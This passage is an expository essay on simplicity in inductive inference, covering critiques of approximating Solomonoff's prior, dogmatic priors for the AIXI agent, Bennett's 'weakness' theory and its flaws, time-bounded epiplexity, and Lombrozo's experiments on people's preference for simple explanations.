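No program can compute Solomonoff's prior, because it would have to determine which of infinitely many programs will eventually print the data and which will run forever. The usual response is to approximate the prior, for instance by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that using an approximation conflicts with the appeal to convergence.

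Defenders respond to the worry about language relativity that priors built on different machines agree in the long run. Neth grants this for the sake of argument, and also grants that an uncomputable ideal may be worth approximating. But a usable approximation must itself be computable, and he argues that it should obey the ordinary laws of probability.

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that for every computable prior, there is a computable sequence that the prior fails to predict. Each bit of the sequence is the one to which the prior gives the lower probability, given the bits so far, or 0 if there is a tie. Because the prior is computable, a program can generate this sequence. The prior never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ and the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

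The theorem that guarantees agreement no longer applies when two approximations give zero probability to different possibilities. Suppose one learner treats every bit as a fair coin toss, and another gives a probability of 1/2 to fair tosses and 1/2 to zeros forever. If the data are all zeros, the second learner becomes nearly certain that the zeros will never end, while the first still gives this a probability of zero, so the same evidence brings them close to the greatest possible disagreement. Neth cites a general theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something another rules out, the first prior must also give positive probability to this kind of polarisation.

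So using convergence to solve the problem of language requires a prior that nobody can compute. Replacing that prior with computable approximations loses the guarantee of convergence. A defender could accept only approximations that rule out the same things, but there would be some computable pattern that all of them miss, and Solomonoff's prior was supposed to cover every computable pattern.

Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since it seems that any brain or computer can only represent and act on a computable one. If that is right, we can't say that she really believes the uncomputable prior and uses the approximations only to report it.

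Solomonoff knew that every computable method has a blind spot, and saw it as an advantage of his prior that it has none. His practical advice was to search for good models as long as time allows, and to estimate future errors by testing the models on held-out data. More searching brings the approximation closer to the ideal, although nobody can tell how close it is. Sterkenburg replies that the learner still needs a rule for when to stop searching and predict. If a program can follow the rule, the whole procedure is a computable predictor with its own blind spot. If no program can follow it, the ideal isn't within practical reach.

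Neth's argument shows that agreement isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that two approximations built on ordinary programming languages would ever disagree about emeralds. They may well agree, but if so, it would be because the languages are similar.

Sterkenburg's review goes further, arguing that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal under some choice of universal machine and time limit. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable predictor, and amounts to little more than considering as many hypotheses as possible. Anyone who recommends a particular machine or approximation is arguing for a particular inductive bias.

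The review also no longer supports the suggestion in Sterkenburg's 2016 paper that Solomonoff's predictor might do as well as any method people could design, if all such methods must be effective. A program can approach the values of Solomonoff's prior from below, but a prediction is the ratio of two of these values, and this ratio can rise or fall as the program runs. The predictor is therefore not effective, so it doesn't belong to the class of methods among which it was supposed to be the best.

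### Learners that act

So far the learner has only watched. Sally sees whether the bus ran even if she stayed at home, and the gemmologist's predictions don't affect which emeralds she examines. But when a learner acts, its actions can prevent it from making the observations that would correct it.

In 2000, Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical ideal of such a learner. It applies Solomonoff's prior to all computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, counting distant rewards for less. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how an unlucky choice of universal machine can ruin its performance.

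Suppose AIXI can pull one of two levers, where the left pays 0.1 on average and the right pays 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leike and Hutter's construction starts with an ordinary universal prior and adds a trap environment. The trap behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts until the agent pulls the right lever, and pays nothing from then on. The trap gets 100 times the weight of the ordinary prior. The result is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight.

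The agent now expects about 0.1 from the left lever and at most 1/101 from the right, so it pulls the left. This holds even if it would expect the maximum reward from the right lever under the ordinary prior. The left lever's payout is equally probable with or without the trap, so the odds in favor of the trap stay at 100 to 1 and the agent keeps pulling the left lever forever. It therefore never sees a payout from the right lever, though a single one would refute the trap.

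The learner who started 1,000 bits behind caught up after 1,000 observations, but AIXI never overcomes odds of 100 to 1, a penalty of less than 7 bits. The construction works for any computable rule of behaviour, not only "always pull the left lever", as long as the agent expects the rule to earn more than some small amount. Leike and Hutter call the resulting prior a dogmatic prior. AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, so Solomonoff's convergence holds for those actions, but AIXI needn't learn anything about the actions it avoids.

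Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test and the agent use the same machine, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if they use different ones. On a suitably chosen machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. Leike and Hutter therefore call this kind of optimality "entirely subjective".

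AIXI is also optimal in the weaker sense that no other agent does at least as well in every computable environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter prove that every agent is optimal in this sense. If another agent acts differently, there is an environment that rewards the original agent's action at the point where they first differ and punishes the other's.

These results show what can go wrong, and Leike and Hutter consider the machines in their proofs unnatural, but it is hard to exclude such machines by a general rule. One proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate, and be imitated by, a chosen reference machine using short programs. The dogmatic machine in the lever example needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The number of extra bits the ordinary machine needs to imitate the dogmatic one grows with the complexity of the dogma, but "always pull the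 left lever" is very simple, so the rule may not exclude the dogmatic machine. The rule also requires choosing a reference machine, which brings back the original problem.

A more promising remedy is to change how the agent acts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. With the dogmatic prior, this agent would eventually pick a hypothesis that favours the right lever and discover that the trap isn't real. Another design, BayesExp, adds deliberate exploration, and its average performance approaches the best possible on any universal machine. But Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to try actions it already considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

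## Bennett's argument that complexity is an illusion

Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's success depends on the machine used to measure simplicity. Bennett starts from that result and asks why simple hypotheses so often generalise well anyway. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* argues that a hypothesis generalises because it rules out as little as possible, rather than because it is simple, and that such hypotheses also tend to be short in the languages people use. To make the argument precise, Bennett replaces programs and machines with a theory built from sets.

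### States, facts and statements

The theory starts with a set of states, which are the ways the world can be. Bennett assumes nothing about what a state contains. A fact is the set of states in which it holds. For example, a world might have four states: rain (1), snow (2), sunshine (3) and dry cloud (4). "Wet" is the fact {1, 2}, "dry" is {3, 4} and "sunny" is {3}.

A system's vocabulary is the set of facts it can use. Bennett calls whatever limits the vocabulary an abstraction layer, which could be a laptop's hardware or an animal's body. If the vocabulary includes every possible set of states, there is no abstraction.

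A statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all hold in the same state. Suppose a forecaster's vocabulary is "wet", "dry" and "sunny", and it is never dry or sunny when it is wet. Then {dry, sunny} is a statement, but {wet, dry} and {wet, sunny} are not. A completion of a statement is any statement that contains all of its facts, so every statement is a completion of itself. A statement's extension is the set of all its completions, and its weakness is the number of completions in that set. {dry} has a weakness of 2, because its completions are {dry} and {dry, sunny}. {wet} has a weakness of 1, because its only completion is {wet}.

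Bennett measures description length by counting the facts in a statement. A short statement need not be weak. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, gives the example "all things are blue crabs", which takes few words but rules out almost everything.

### Tasks and policies

A task consists of some inputs and the correct outputs for them. An input is a statement that may describe a situation only partly, and the possible outputs are its completions. In chess, for example, an input could be a game in progress that White can still win, and a correct output would be a continuation in which White wins.

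Bennett's version of a hypothesis is a policy, a statement that the learner uses to choose among outputs. A policy π is correct for a task if the outputs that complete it are exactly the correct ones. If E_I is the set of all completions of the inputs, E_π the extension of the policy and O the set of correct outputs, this means

E_I ∩ E_π = O

The learner sees a child task, which contains only some of the inputs and correct outputs of a larger parent task. Usually several policies are correct for the child task, and the learner tries to pick one that is also correct for the parent. Followers of Occam's razor would pick the shortest, but Bennett would pick the weakest, on the principle that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary", which he calls Bennett's Razor.

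The two rules can disagree. Suppose a learner wants to know on which days an airport closes its runway, and there are four kinds of day:

- foggy, cold and calm
- sunny, frosty, cold and calm
- windy and cold
- hot and calm

The learner has seen the runway close on a foggy day and stay open on a windy day and a hot day, and has a full description of each. {foggy} and {cold, calm} are both correct policies, but {cold} and {calm} alone are not, because each also fits a day when the runway stayed open. The shortest correct policy is {foggy}, which has 4 completions. The weakest is {cold, calm}, which has 5 because it also fits the sunny, frosty day. Bennett's own example of a conflict between the shortest and weakest policies doesn't quite work, because he overlooks a third correct policy that is as short as his shortest and weaker than both of the policies he compares.

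Some critics asked whether a theory that only sorts outputs into correct and incorrect can handle problems with several categories. Bennett (2025) replies in his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines*, that an extra fact can record which category an output belongs to. He credits this solution to Gabriel Simmons, who published a comment on the 2024 paper.

### Is the weakest policy the best bet?

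Bennett tried to prove in 2023 that the weakest correct policy is the one most likely to generalise. All the policies that are correct for the child task agree about its outputs, so they differ only in which other statements they permit. Suppose there are 10 such statements, and the parent task is equally likely to require any set of them. A policy that permits 6 of them covers 2⁶ of the 2¹⁰ possible sets, or 1 in 16. A policy that permits 8 covers 2⁸, or 1 in 4. In general,

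probability of success = 2^(unseen statements the policy permits) / 2^(all unseen statements)

and the weakest policy has the best chance.

However, this isn't a count of the tasks for which a policy is correct. By Bennett's definition, once we fix the inputs and the policy, exactly one set of correct outputs makes that policy correct, so every policy is correct for the same number of tasks. If all tasks are equally probable, as Bennett assumes, a weak policy has no advantage over a strong one.

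The AI researcher Nora Belrose told Bennett that he was miscounting tasks. Bennett credits her in his thesis and calls the error significant. His corrected proof treats tasks with the same correct outputs as a single task, so the task count is no longer the same for every policy.

The new count still doesn't give Bennett's formula. If a policy permits a correct output, it also permits every completion of that output. These completions are also possible outputs, so by the definition of a correct policy, they must be correct too. Many of the sets in the formula contain an output but omit one of its completions, so they can't be the correct outputs of any task the policy gets right.

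The formula does hold under a more lenient standard, where a policy succeeds if it permits everything the task requires, whatever else it permits. In the airport example, {cold, calm} permits the sunny, frosty day, so it is safe whether or not the runway closes on such days. But if the runway closes only in fog, a manager using that policy would cancel flights unnecessarily, so {foggy} is the better policy if false alarms are costly.

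The lenient standard also favours statements with very little content. Bennett points out that, before any examples, the best policy is the empty statement, which permits everything. Suppose a gemmologist's vocabulary has three facts: "all emeralds are green", "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds examined before t are green". Someone will examine a new emerald after t, so the first two can't both hold. Each has 2 completions, itself and its combination with the third. The third has 3, itself and its combination with either of the others. Weakness therefore doesn't separate green from grue, and the weakest of the three statements leaves open the colour of the new emerald.

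Bennett defends the assumption that all tasks are equally probable by arguing that any other distribution would add an unnecessary assumption. But Belrose's correction makes it hard to see equal probability as neutral, because we must first decide which tasks count as the same. All policies do equally well if we give equal probability to every pair of inputs and correct outputs, but not if we give it to every set of correct outputs.

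### The arithmetic experiment

Bennett also compared the two rules in an experiment with binary addition and multiplication. Each correct answer was a string of 4 input bits followed by 4 output bits. For example, 2 + 3 = 5 could be written as 10 11 0101. Four input bits allow 16 pairs of numbers, so there were 16 correct strings for each operation. In each trial, the program deleted the bit at one position from all 16 strings, and the task was to restore it.

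Bennett gave the program between 4 and 14 of the complete strings. It then found the weakest policy and the shortest policy that fitted them, in a language equivalent to logical formulas built from "and", "or" and "not". A policy generalised if, among all the ways of filling in the missing bits, it permitted exactly the 16 correct strings. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples. He also recorded the average share of the 16 correct strings that each policy permitted.

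| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest: generalised | Shortest: generalised | Weakest: share of correct strings | Shortest: share of correct strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% | 75% | 48% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% | 91% | 69% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% | 98% | 91% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% | 74% | 58% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% | 86% | 78% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% | 96% | 93% |

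With 14 examples, the weakest policy did better by 44 percentage points on addition and 25 on multiplication. Both gaps are well outside the margins of error, which were about 10 points for addition and 5 or 6 for multiplication. With 6 examples, the two rules did almost equally well on addition.

In Bennett's summary of the results, the weakest policy generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest. Both ends of that range come from trials with 6 examples, where the rates were 11% against 10% and 5% against 1%. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* he calls this a 110–500% improvement, which overstates it, because a rate that is 110% of another is only 10% higher.

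The last two columns are weaker evidence because they don't count the wrong strings that a policy permits, which favours permissive policies. Also, a program given 14 of the 16 strings starts with 87.5% of them.

The rates of generalisation are better evidence, because a policy failed if it permitted even one wrong string, which is a stricter standard than the one in Bennett's formula. But addition and multiplication are not randomly chosen tasks. If coin tosses had determined the 16 answers, the 14 examples would have carried no information about the other two, and neither rule could have beaten the other on average. The no-free-lunch theorems cover this situation and show that no learner does best across all possible problems. The weakest policy's advantage must therefore come from how well the rule and its logical language suit arithmetic. In another language, the weakest and shortest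 policies might both have been different.

### A name for every fact

Bennett's claim that complexity is an illusion rests on Proposition 1 of *Is Complexity an Illusion?*. According to this proposition, if there is no abstraction, a learner can always minimize complexity without reducing the number of examples it needs to learn a task.

Every set of states is a fact, so for any statement l, the set of states in which all of l's facts hold is itself a fact, f. Since the vocabulary includes every fact, the learner can replace l with {f}, which has a length of 1. Every behaviour therefore has a description one fact long, so length can't help the learner pick out the policies that will generalise.

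The replacement is harmless only if l and {f} are equivalent. Bennett calls two statements equivalent when they have the same extension, and he claims that l and {f} do because f is exactly where the facts in l overlap. But a statement's extension consists of the statements that contain it. If l is {a, b}, then {f} contains neither a nor b, so it belongs to its own extension but not to l's. The two extensions are therefore different.

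For example, take a world with three states and a name for every fact. Let a = {1, 2}, b = {1, 3} and f = {1}. The statements {a, b} and {f} are each true only in state 1. The facts that hold in state 1 are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. A completion of {a, b} can include or leave out each of the other two facts, which gives 4 completions. A completion of {f} can include or leave out each of the other three, which gives 8.

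This also affects the conclusion. Adding a fact that a statement already implies halves the statement's weakness, because exactly half of its completions include that fact. So if two statements hold in the same states, the shorter one is always weaker in Bennett's sense. If weaker policies generalise better, as he believes, shortening a policy in this way should help it generalise, which is the opposite of what he set out to prove. His thesis repeats the proposition with the same mistaken equality.

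We can repair the argument by calling two statements equivalent when they are true in the same states. Then {a, b} and {f} are equivalent, and every statement has an equivalent that is one fact long. We must also measure weakness by counting completions that are true in the same states only once, which gives both {a, b} and {f} a weakness of 1. With every fact named, a statement that holds in n states has a weakness of 2ⁿ − 1, however many facts it contains. Length can now always be 1 while weakness varies, as Bennett intended.

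The repaired proposition goes further than the earlier examples of language relativity, which showed that we can always find a language that makes a chosen hypothesis short. Bennett describes a single language in which all hypotheses are equally short. No universal machine can do this, because there are only two one-bit programs. Bennett's language can because he measures length by counting facts and ignores how many bits it takes to specify one. A world with 1,000 states has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ facts. If all their names are equally long, the facts are still tied, but each name takes 1,000 bits.

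Bennett takes that language to show how things are without any interpreter, so he concludes that complexity isn't a property of the world. Someone who agrees with Lewis that some properties are more natural than others could reply that it is just one more language, which treats green and grue alike and so leaves out a real difference between them. The proposition can't settle this, because it assumes that every set of states has the same standing.

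### Why simplicity would still seem to work

To explain why simple hypotheses so often generalise well if complexity is an illusion, Bennett starts from the fact that every real system has a finite vocabulary and so cannot name everything. Bodies and computers take up space, and physics limits how much information a bounded region can hold. Some statements therefore have no equivalent made of a single fact, and their lengths differ.

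According to Proposition 2 of *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, a finite vocabulary can make simplicity correlate with weakness. If it does, and if weakness makes policies generalise, then simple policies will generalise well even though simplicity contributes nothing. Bennett compares this to the way people who ride in ambulances are more likely to die than people who don't, mostly because serious injuries lead to both the ride and the death. The injury is a confounder, a common cause that makes one of its effects look like the cause of the other. Bennett thinks weakness is likewise a confounder that causes both simplicity and generalisation.

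His example uses the facts a = {1, 2, 4} and b = {1, 3, 4}. With only these two in the vocabulary, {a} and {b} each have 2 completions, while {a, b} has 1, so the longer statement is the stronger one. But this would happen in any vocabulary, because adding a fact to a statement always reduces the number of completions. The vocabulary matters only when neither statement contains the other, as with {foggy} and {cold, calm}, where the longer statement was the weaker one. The proposition therefore shows that simplicity and weakness can go together, but not that they usually do. Bennett's *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) makes the stronger claim that simpler forms must express weaker constraints if a finite vocabulary is to make accurate predictions.

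That depends on where vocabularies come from. Engineers design computer languages to be as versatile as possible for their purpose, so they have reason to give short forms to policies that are useful in many situations. Bennett argues that natural selection does something similar. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) treats an organism's body as a finite vocabulary that evolution has narrowed to what matters for survival. A large vocabulary slows learning because the number of possible policies grows exponentially with its size, but a small one can still express versatile policies if it gives them short forms.

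In his thesis, Bennett imagines building a language from only 100 words. We would choose "hot" and "wet" before "sultry" because they are useful in more situations. He also mentions Huffman coding, which compresses data by giving the shortest codes to the most common messages.

These comparisons support the idea that people have short forms for whatever they often need to express, which isn't always a weak hypothesis. For example, people often need to think about anger, so an angry thunder god seemed a simple explanation of lightning. But it is a very specific hypothesis and doesn't generalise well. Simplicity may be a poor guide to one kind of task if the vocabulary was shaped by another.

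Researchers could test for confounding by comparing policies that are equally weak but differ in length. If Bennett is right, the shorter ones should generalise no better. His arithmetic experiment showed that choosing by weakness beat choosing by length on two tasks, but it didn't make this comparison, so length might still help among equally weak policies.

### Weakness also depends on the vocabulary

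Bennett rejects simplicity as a guide because it depends on the language of description, but so does weakness. With the vocabulary "wet", "dry" and "sunny", {dry} is weaker than {wet} because it has 2 completions and {wet} has 1. Suppose the forecaster then learns the words "rainy", for {1}, and "snowy", for {2}. Now {wet} is the weaker of the two, because it can stand alone or be combined with either new word, which gives it 3 completions, while {dry} still has 2.

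Learning more words for kinds of wet weather reverses which statement is weaker, even though the weather and the meanings of "wet" and "dry" haven't changed. If both statements fitted the forecaster's records, Bennett's Razor would favour {dry} before the new words and {wet} afterwards. Even before the new words, {sunny} has 2 completions, so it is as weak as {dry}, although {sunny} holds in half as many states.

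Bennett thinks weakness has an objective value when there is no abstraction. If the forecaster had a name for all 16 sets of states, {wet} and {dry} would be equally weak, because each holds in two of the four states. Weakness has an advantage over description length here, because it can still distinguish between hypotheses when every fact has a name, while length cannot.

But the result depends on how we divide the world into states. If we split rain into light rain and heavy rain, "wet" holds in three states out of five, so it becomes weaker than "dry". Bennett would say that real states can't be split, because they are the most basic differences in the world. Yet his thesis describes the full set of states as unknowable and infinite, so no learner could count them. For infinite languages he replaces counting with a mathematical measure of size, and someone has to choose that measure.

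### From weakness to freedom

Bennett (2026), in *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, renames weakness "freedom", because people disliked the old name, and states more clearly the assumption about the future under which it helps. The paper assumes that each new situation requires one or more outputs, and that every possible combination is equally likely. A policy is compatible with the future if it permits all the required outputs. Three possible outputs give seven combinations. A policy that permits one output is compatible with 1 of them, a policy that permits two outputs is compatible with 3, and a policy that permits all three is compatible with all 7. The probability that a policy is compatible is exactly proportional to its freedom.

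Bennett now states openly that the theorem uses the lenient standard, which doesn't penalise extra outputs. He notes that a theorem about exact correctness would also have to specify which outputs are forbidden. He also acknowledges that a different pattern of demands can reverse the ranking. In an example with four situations and six possible outputs in each, a policy that permits two outputs in every situation has a freedom of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. A policy that permits all six in one situation and one in each of the others has a freedom of 63 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 63. If the only future demand is for one output in one situation, chosen at random from the 24 possibilities, the first policy permits 8 of them and the second permits 9, so the policy with less freedom is more likely to meet the demand.

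Bennett also experimented with neural networks, using a training method called Explorative Modeling, in which a network produces several candidate outputs for each example and learns only from the closest. In 144 training runs, networks that produced more candidates generally ended up with a wider range of outputs.

He then compared two ways of choosing among trained networks in 30 simulated worlds. In training, some of the 12 possible outputs were much more common than others, but in the new situations all 12 were equally common. One method chose the network that did best on data like the training data. The other considered networks that did almost as well and chose among them mainly by how much freedom they had in the new situations. A network succeeded if at least one of eight attempts matched the target. Choosing by freedom raised the average success rate from 31.7% to 38.9% and did better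 in 29 of the 30 worlds.

The test suited the freedom method because the new situations rewarded variety, and wrong attempts didn't count against a network as long as one of its eight was right. The method also used unlabelled examples of the new situations, which the other method never saw. It usually picked networks that had produced more candidates per example in training. When Bennett compared only networks trained with the same settings, the gain shrank from 7.2 percentage points to about 0.6, but stayed positive in every world.

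Bennett's *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026) extends the argument to flatness, a property of trained neural networks that researchers have linked to good generalisation. Rewriting a network's internal numbers can make it look about a hundred times less flat without changing its predictions. Bennett concludes that flatness, like simplicity, depends on the encoding and can't be what makes networks generalise. But he warns in his 2026 paper on freedom that changing the language changes the value of freedom, so researchers must settle on one language before comparing networks.

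## Complexity for minds with limited powers

Two researchers who agree on a language can still disagree about how complex something is if one has far more computing power. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for this difference, because it sets no limit on how long the shortest program may run or how long it may take to find.

### Short programs that look random

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the string using a program of perhaps a few thousand bits, so the string has low Kolmogorov complexity. Someone without the seed could try every possible seed, but there are 2²⁵⁶ of them, and a computer that tested a trillion a second would need more than 10⁵⁷ years.

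Cryptographers call a generator secure if no fast test can tell its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. This also means no fast program can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. No one has proved that such generators exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on the conjecture that they do.

If a bus company drew up its timetable with a secure pseudorandom generator, Sally would do no better than chance at predicting the next bus, however carefully she kept her records. An employee with the seed would predict every bus correctly. Even if both used the same language and the same kind of computer, the timetable would be simple for the employee and random for Sally.

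### Structure and noise under a time limit

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, set out to measure how much an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. They start from the two-part code, a standard tool in statistics. The first part describes a model, which assigns a probability to every possible dataset. The second part uses those probabilities to encode the observed data. A more detailed model makes the first part longer but may shorten the second, and the best model gives the smallest total length.

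Finzi and colleagues then add a time limit T, and consider only models whose probabilities a program can calculate, and draw samples from, in at most T steps. If X is the source of the data, the best permitted model P* is the program P that minimises

|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The epiplexity of X is the length of this program, and the time-bounded entropy is the average length of the second part:

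S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = the average of log₂ 1/P*(X)

Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

For example, suppose the data are a million bits long. A 100-bit model that treats every bit as a fair coin toss leaves the encoded data at a million bits, for a total of 1,000,100. A 20,000-bit model that captures some patterns might shorten the encoded data to 900,000 bits, for a total of 920,000. If no permitted model gives a smaller total, the epiplexity is 20,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 900,000. But if the longer model runs too slowly for a weaker observer, whose best model is the coin-toss one, the same data have an epiplexity of 100 bits and a time-bounded entropy of a million.

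The average in these formulas matters for pseudorandom generators. A program that prints one particular output can contain the seed, but a model of the source has to cover the outputs of every seed. With unlimited time, the model could check a string against all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, and the entropy would be only 256 bits. Under a realistic time limit, it can do little better than treat the bits as coin tosses.

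Finzi and colleagues proved this for any secure generator. If the output has n bits and no fast test has an advantage greater than ε in telling it from random bits, the time-bounded entropy is more than n − 2 − nε bits, and the epiplexity is at most c + nε, where c is a small constant. With a million bits and an advantage of one in a billion, nε is a thousandth of a bit, so the output counts as almost pure noise.

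A simple alternation such as 010101 has low epiplexity because a tiny model predicts it, and so does a record of coin tosses, because no model helps predict it. High epiplexity requires patterns that take a long program to capture. Finzi and colleagues proved only that, for some sources, epiplexity grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length, a very slow rate. The evidence that real data contain much more structure than this comes from experiments.

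### Estimating structure from a training curve

Nobody can search through all the permitted programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as models. As a network trains, it predicts each new item before learning from it. Its loss on each item is −log₂ of the probability it gave that item, which usually starts high and falls as the network learns.

The simpler of the two methods for estimating epiplexity subtracts the finished network's loss on each item from the network's loss when that item first appeared in training, then adds up the differences. On a graph, this is roughly the area between the training curve and its final level. If the loss averages 2 bits above its final level for the first 10,000 items and then stays at that level, the estimated epiplexity is 20,000 bits. The area is zero for coin tosses, because the loss never falls, and small for a simple pattern, because the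 loss falls almost at once. The finished network's loss on new data gives the estimate of time-bounded entropy.

This method isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. The second method trains a "student" network on samples from a "teacher" network and counts the bits needed to specify those samples, given what the student already expects. It produces an actual code for the student, but usually takes 2 to 10 times as long. The first, simpler method typically gives estimates several times larger, but the two tend to agree on which datasets have more structure, so their rankings are more trustworthy than their bit counts. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) also notes that both methods require too much computation to steer a network directly at each step of training.

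### Three rules of the same length

Finzi and colleagues tested their measures on elementary cellular automata. Such an automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values can occur in eight combinations, so a rule takes just eight bits to specify, and there are 256 rules.

The researchers trained language models to predict what a random starting row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. Each rule's dataset contained 100 million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads.

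| Rule | A cell becomes 1 if | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | its left neighbour was 0 | low | low |
| 30 | either its left neighbour was 1, or at least one of itself and its right neighbour was, but not both | high | low |
| 54 | either it was 1, or at least one of its neighbours was, but not both | medium | high |

Rule 15 only shifts and flips the row, and the models learned it quickly. They made no progress on rule 30. Under rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and the models improved slowly throughout training. The three rules are the same length, but they produced data that was simple, apparently random and rich in structure, respectively.

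However, an ordinary program can compute 48 steps of any of these rules with 48 × 64 = 3,072 updates. Even a network with only a million parameters performs about two million operations for each token it predicts, so a time limit that allows the network also allows the short, exact program. By the formal definition, an observer who knows the starting row would find little epiplexity and almost no entropy under any of the rules. The measurements therefore describe networks that predict the final row directly, not every observer with the same time limit. The definition can accommodate this, since Finzi and colleagues allow it to be restricted to a particular class of models.

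In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues had some networks write out the intermediate rows. With little computing power, these networks did worse than those that predicted the final row directly. Above a certain amount, they suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the rule step by step. Until then, extra computing power had revealed more structure, but now the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply because a short rule explained all of it. The researchers think such a drop is unusual, and expect more computing power to reveal more structure in most natural data.

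The order of the data also matters to a limited observer. The researchers trained networks on chess games written as the moves followed by the final position, or as the final position followed by the moves. Both versions contain the same information, but working out the moves from the position is harder than working out the position from the moves. With enough computing power, the harder order, with the position first, gave higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, networks that had learned from this order were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. The extra structure helped with that task, but high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a network learns will be useful for any particular one.

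### What is objective about epiplexity

Epiplexity depends on what the observer already knows as well as on the time limit. Like Kolmogorov complexity, it also depends on the choice of universal machine. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, illustrates the role of knowledge with a program that simulates financial crises. A risk model can learn a great deal from the simulated price movements, but an observer who already has the simulator's code has much less left to learn from them.

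Once we specify the source, the machine, the time limit and what the observer already knows, epiplexity has an objective value. In principle, researchers could find it by checking every program up to a certain length, because they can stop each one at the time limit, but this would be far too slow to use. No such procedure exists for Kolmogorov complexity, which has no time limit.

*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static quantity that doesn't depend on how learning is carried out. That is true of the definition, but estimates of epiplexity depend on the network and how well the researchers tune its training.

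So Bennett is right that this kind of complexity isn't a property of the data alone. But "illusion" suggests a mistake, and Sally isn't making one when she treats the bus company's timetable as random, because she can't make a better prediction with the time and knowledge she has.

### One disease or two

People also have limited time and memory. Psychologists can't directly measure the length of a person's mental program, but they can ask people to choose between explanations. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students at an elite university about an alien called Treda, who has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only purple spots. When the students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% said that Tritchet's syndrome alone was the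 most satisfying explanation.

They might have assumed that the three diseases were equally common, which would make one disease more likely than two. So in a second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme case, 50 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, while the other two diseases affected 610 and 620 aliens. If those two diseases occur independently, about 504 aliens have both, so having both is about ten times as probable as having the single disease. In a third experiment, 108 students saw pictures of individual aliens, with and without each disease, instead of reading the totals.

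| Probability of the two diseases compared with the single disease | Chose the single disease after reading totals | Chose the single disease after seeing individual cases |
|---|---|---|
| one-fifteenth | 94% | 96% |
| slightly higher | 89% | 59% |
| twice as high | 67% | 56% |
| ten times as high | 39% | 41% |

The students took probability into account, but started with a bias toward the simpler explanation. Lombrozo calculated that those in the second experiment behaved as if it had been about four times as probable as the more complex one before they considered the numbers. Most could have done the arithmetic, since 69% correctly solved a problem of the same kind on the next page.

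The choice of explanation also seems to have affected memory. In the third experiment, about 7% of the aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms. When the pair of diseases was twice as probable as the single disease, students who had chosen the single disease put that figure at 19% on average, compared with 8% for those who had chosen the pair.

In a fourth experiment, the students didn't have to calculate how many aliens had both diseases, because they were told. The pair of diseases was one and a half times as probable as the single disease. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% at the same odds in the second experiment. Simplicity seems to matter most when people would otherwise have to work out the probabilities themselves.

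Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, examined this more closely in two studies, each with 233 American adults. In the first, participants rated how probable or how satisfying each explanation was, from 0 to 100. They also estimated how common each disease or pair of diseases was, and how likely it was to produce both symptoms. On average, they judged the single disease to be more common (33 against 23) and more likely to produce the symptoms (81 against 66). After the researchers allowed for these estimates, the single disease still had a 27-point advantage.

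In the second study, new participants received the numbers that the first group had estimated. The advantage of simpler explanations in probability ratings fell from about 28 points to 13, but in satisfaction ratings it fell only from 28 to 24, a change small enough to be due to chance. So people seem to use simplicity partly as a substitute for a difficult calculation, but they also find simple explanations more satisfying for some other reason.

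### When people accept more causes

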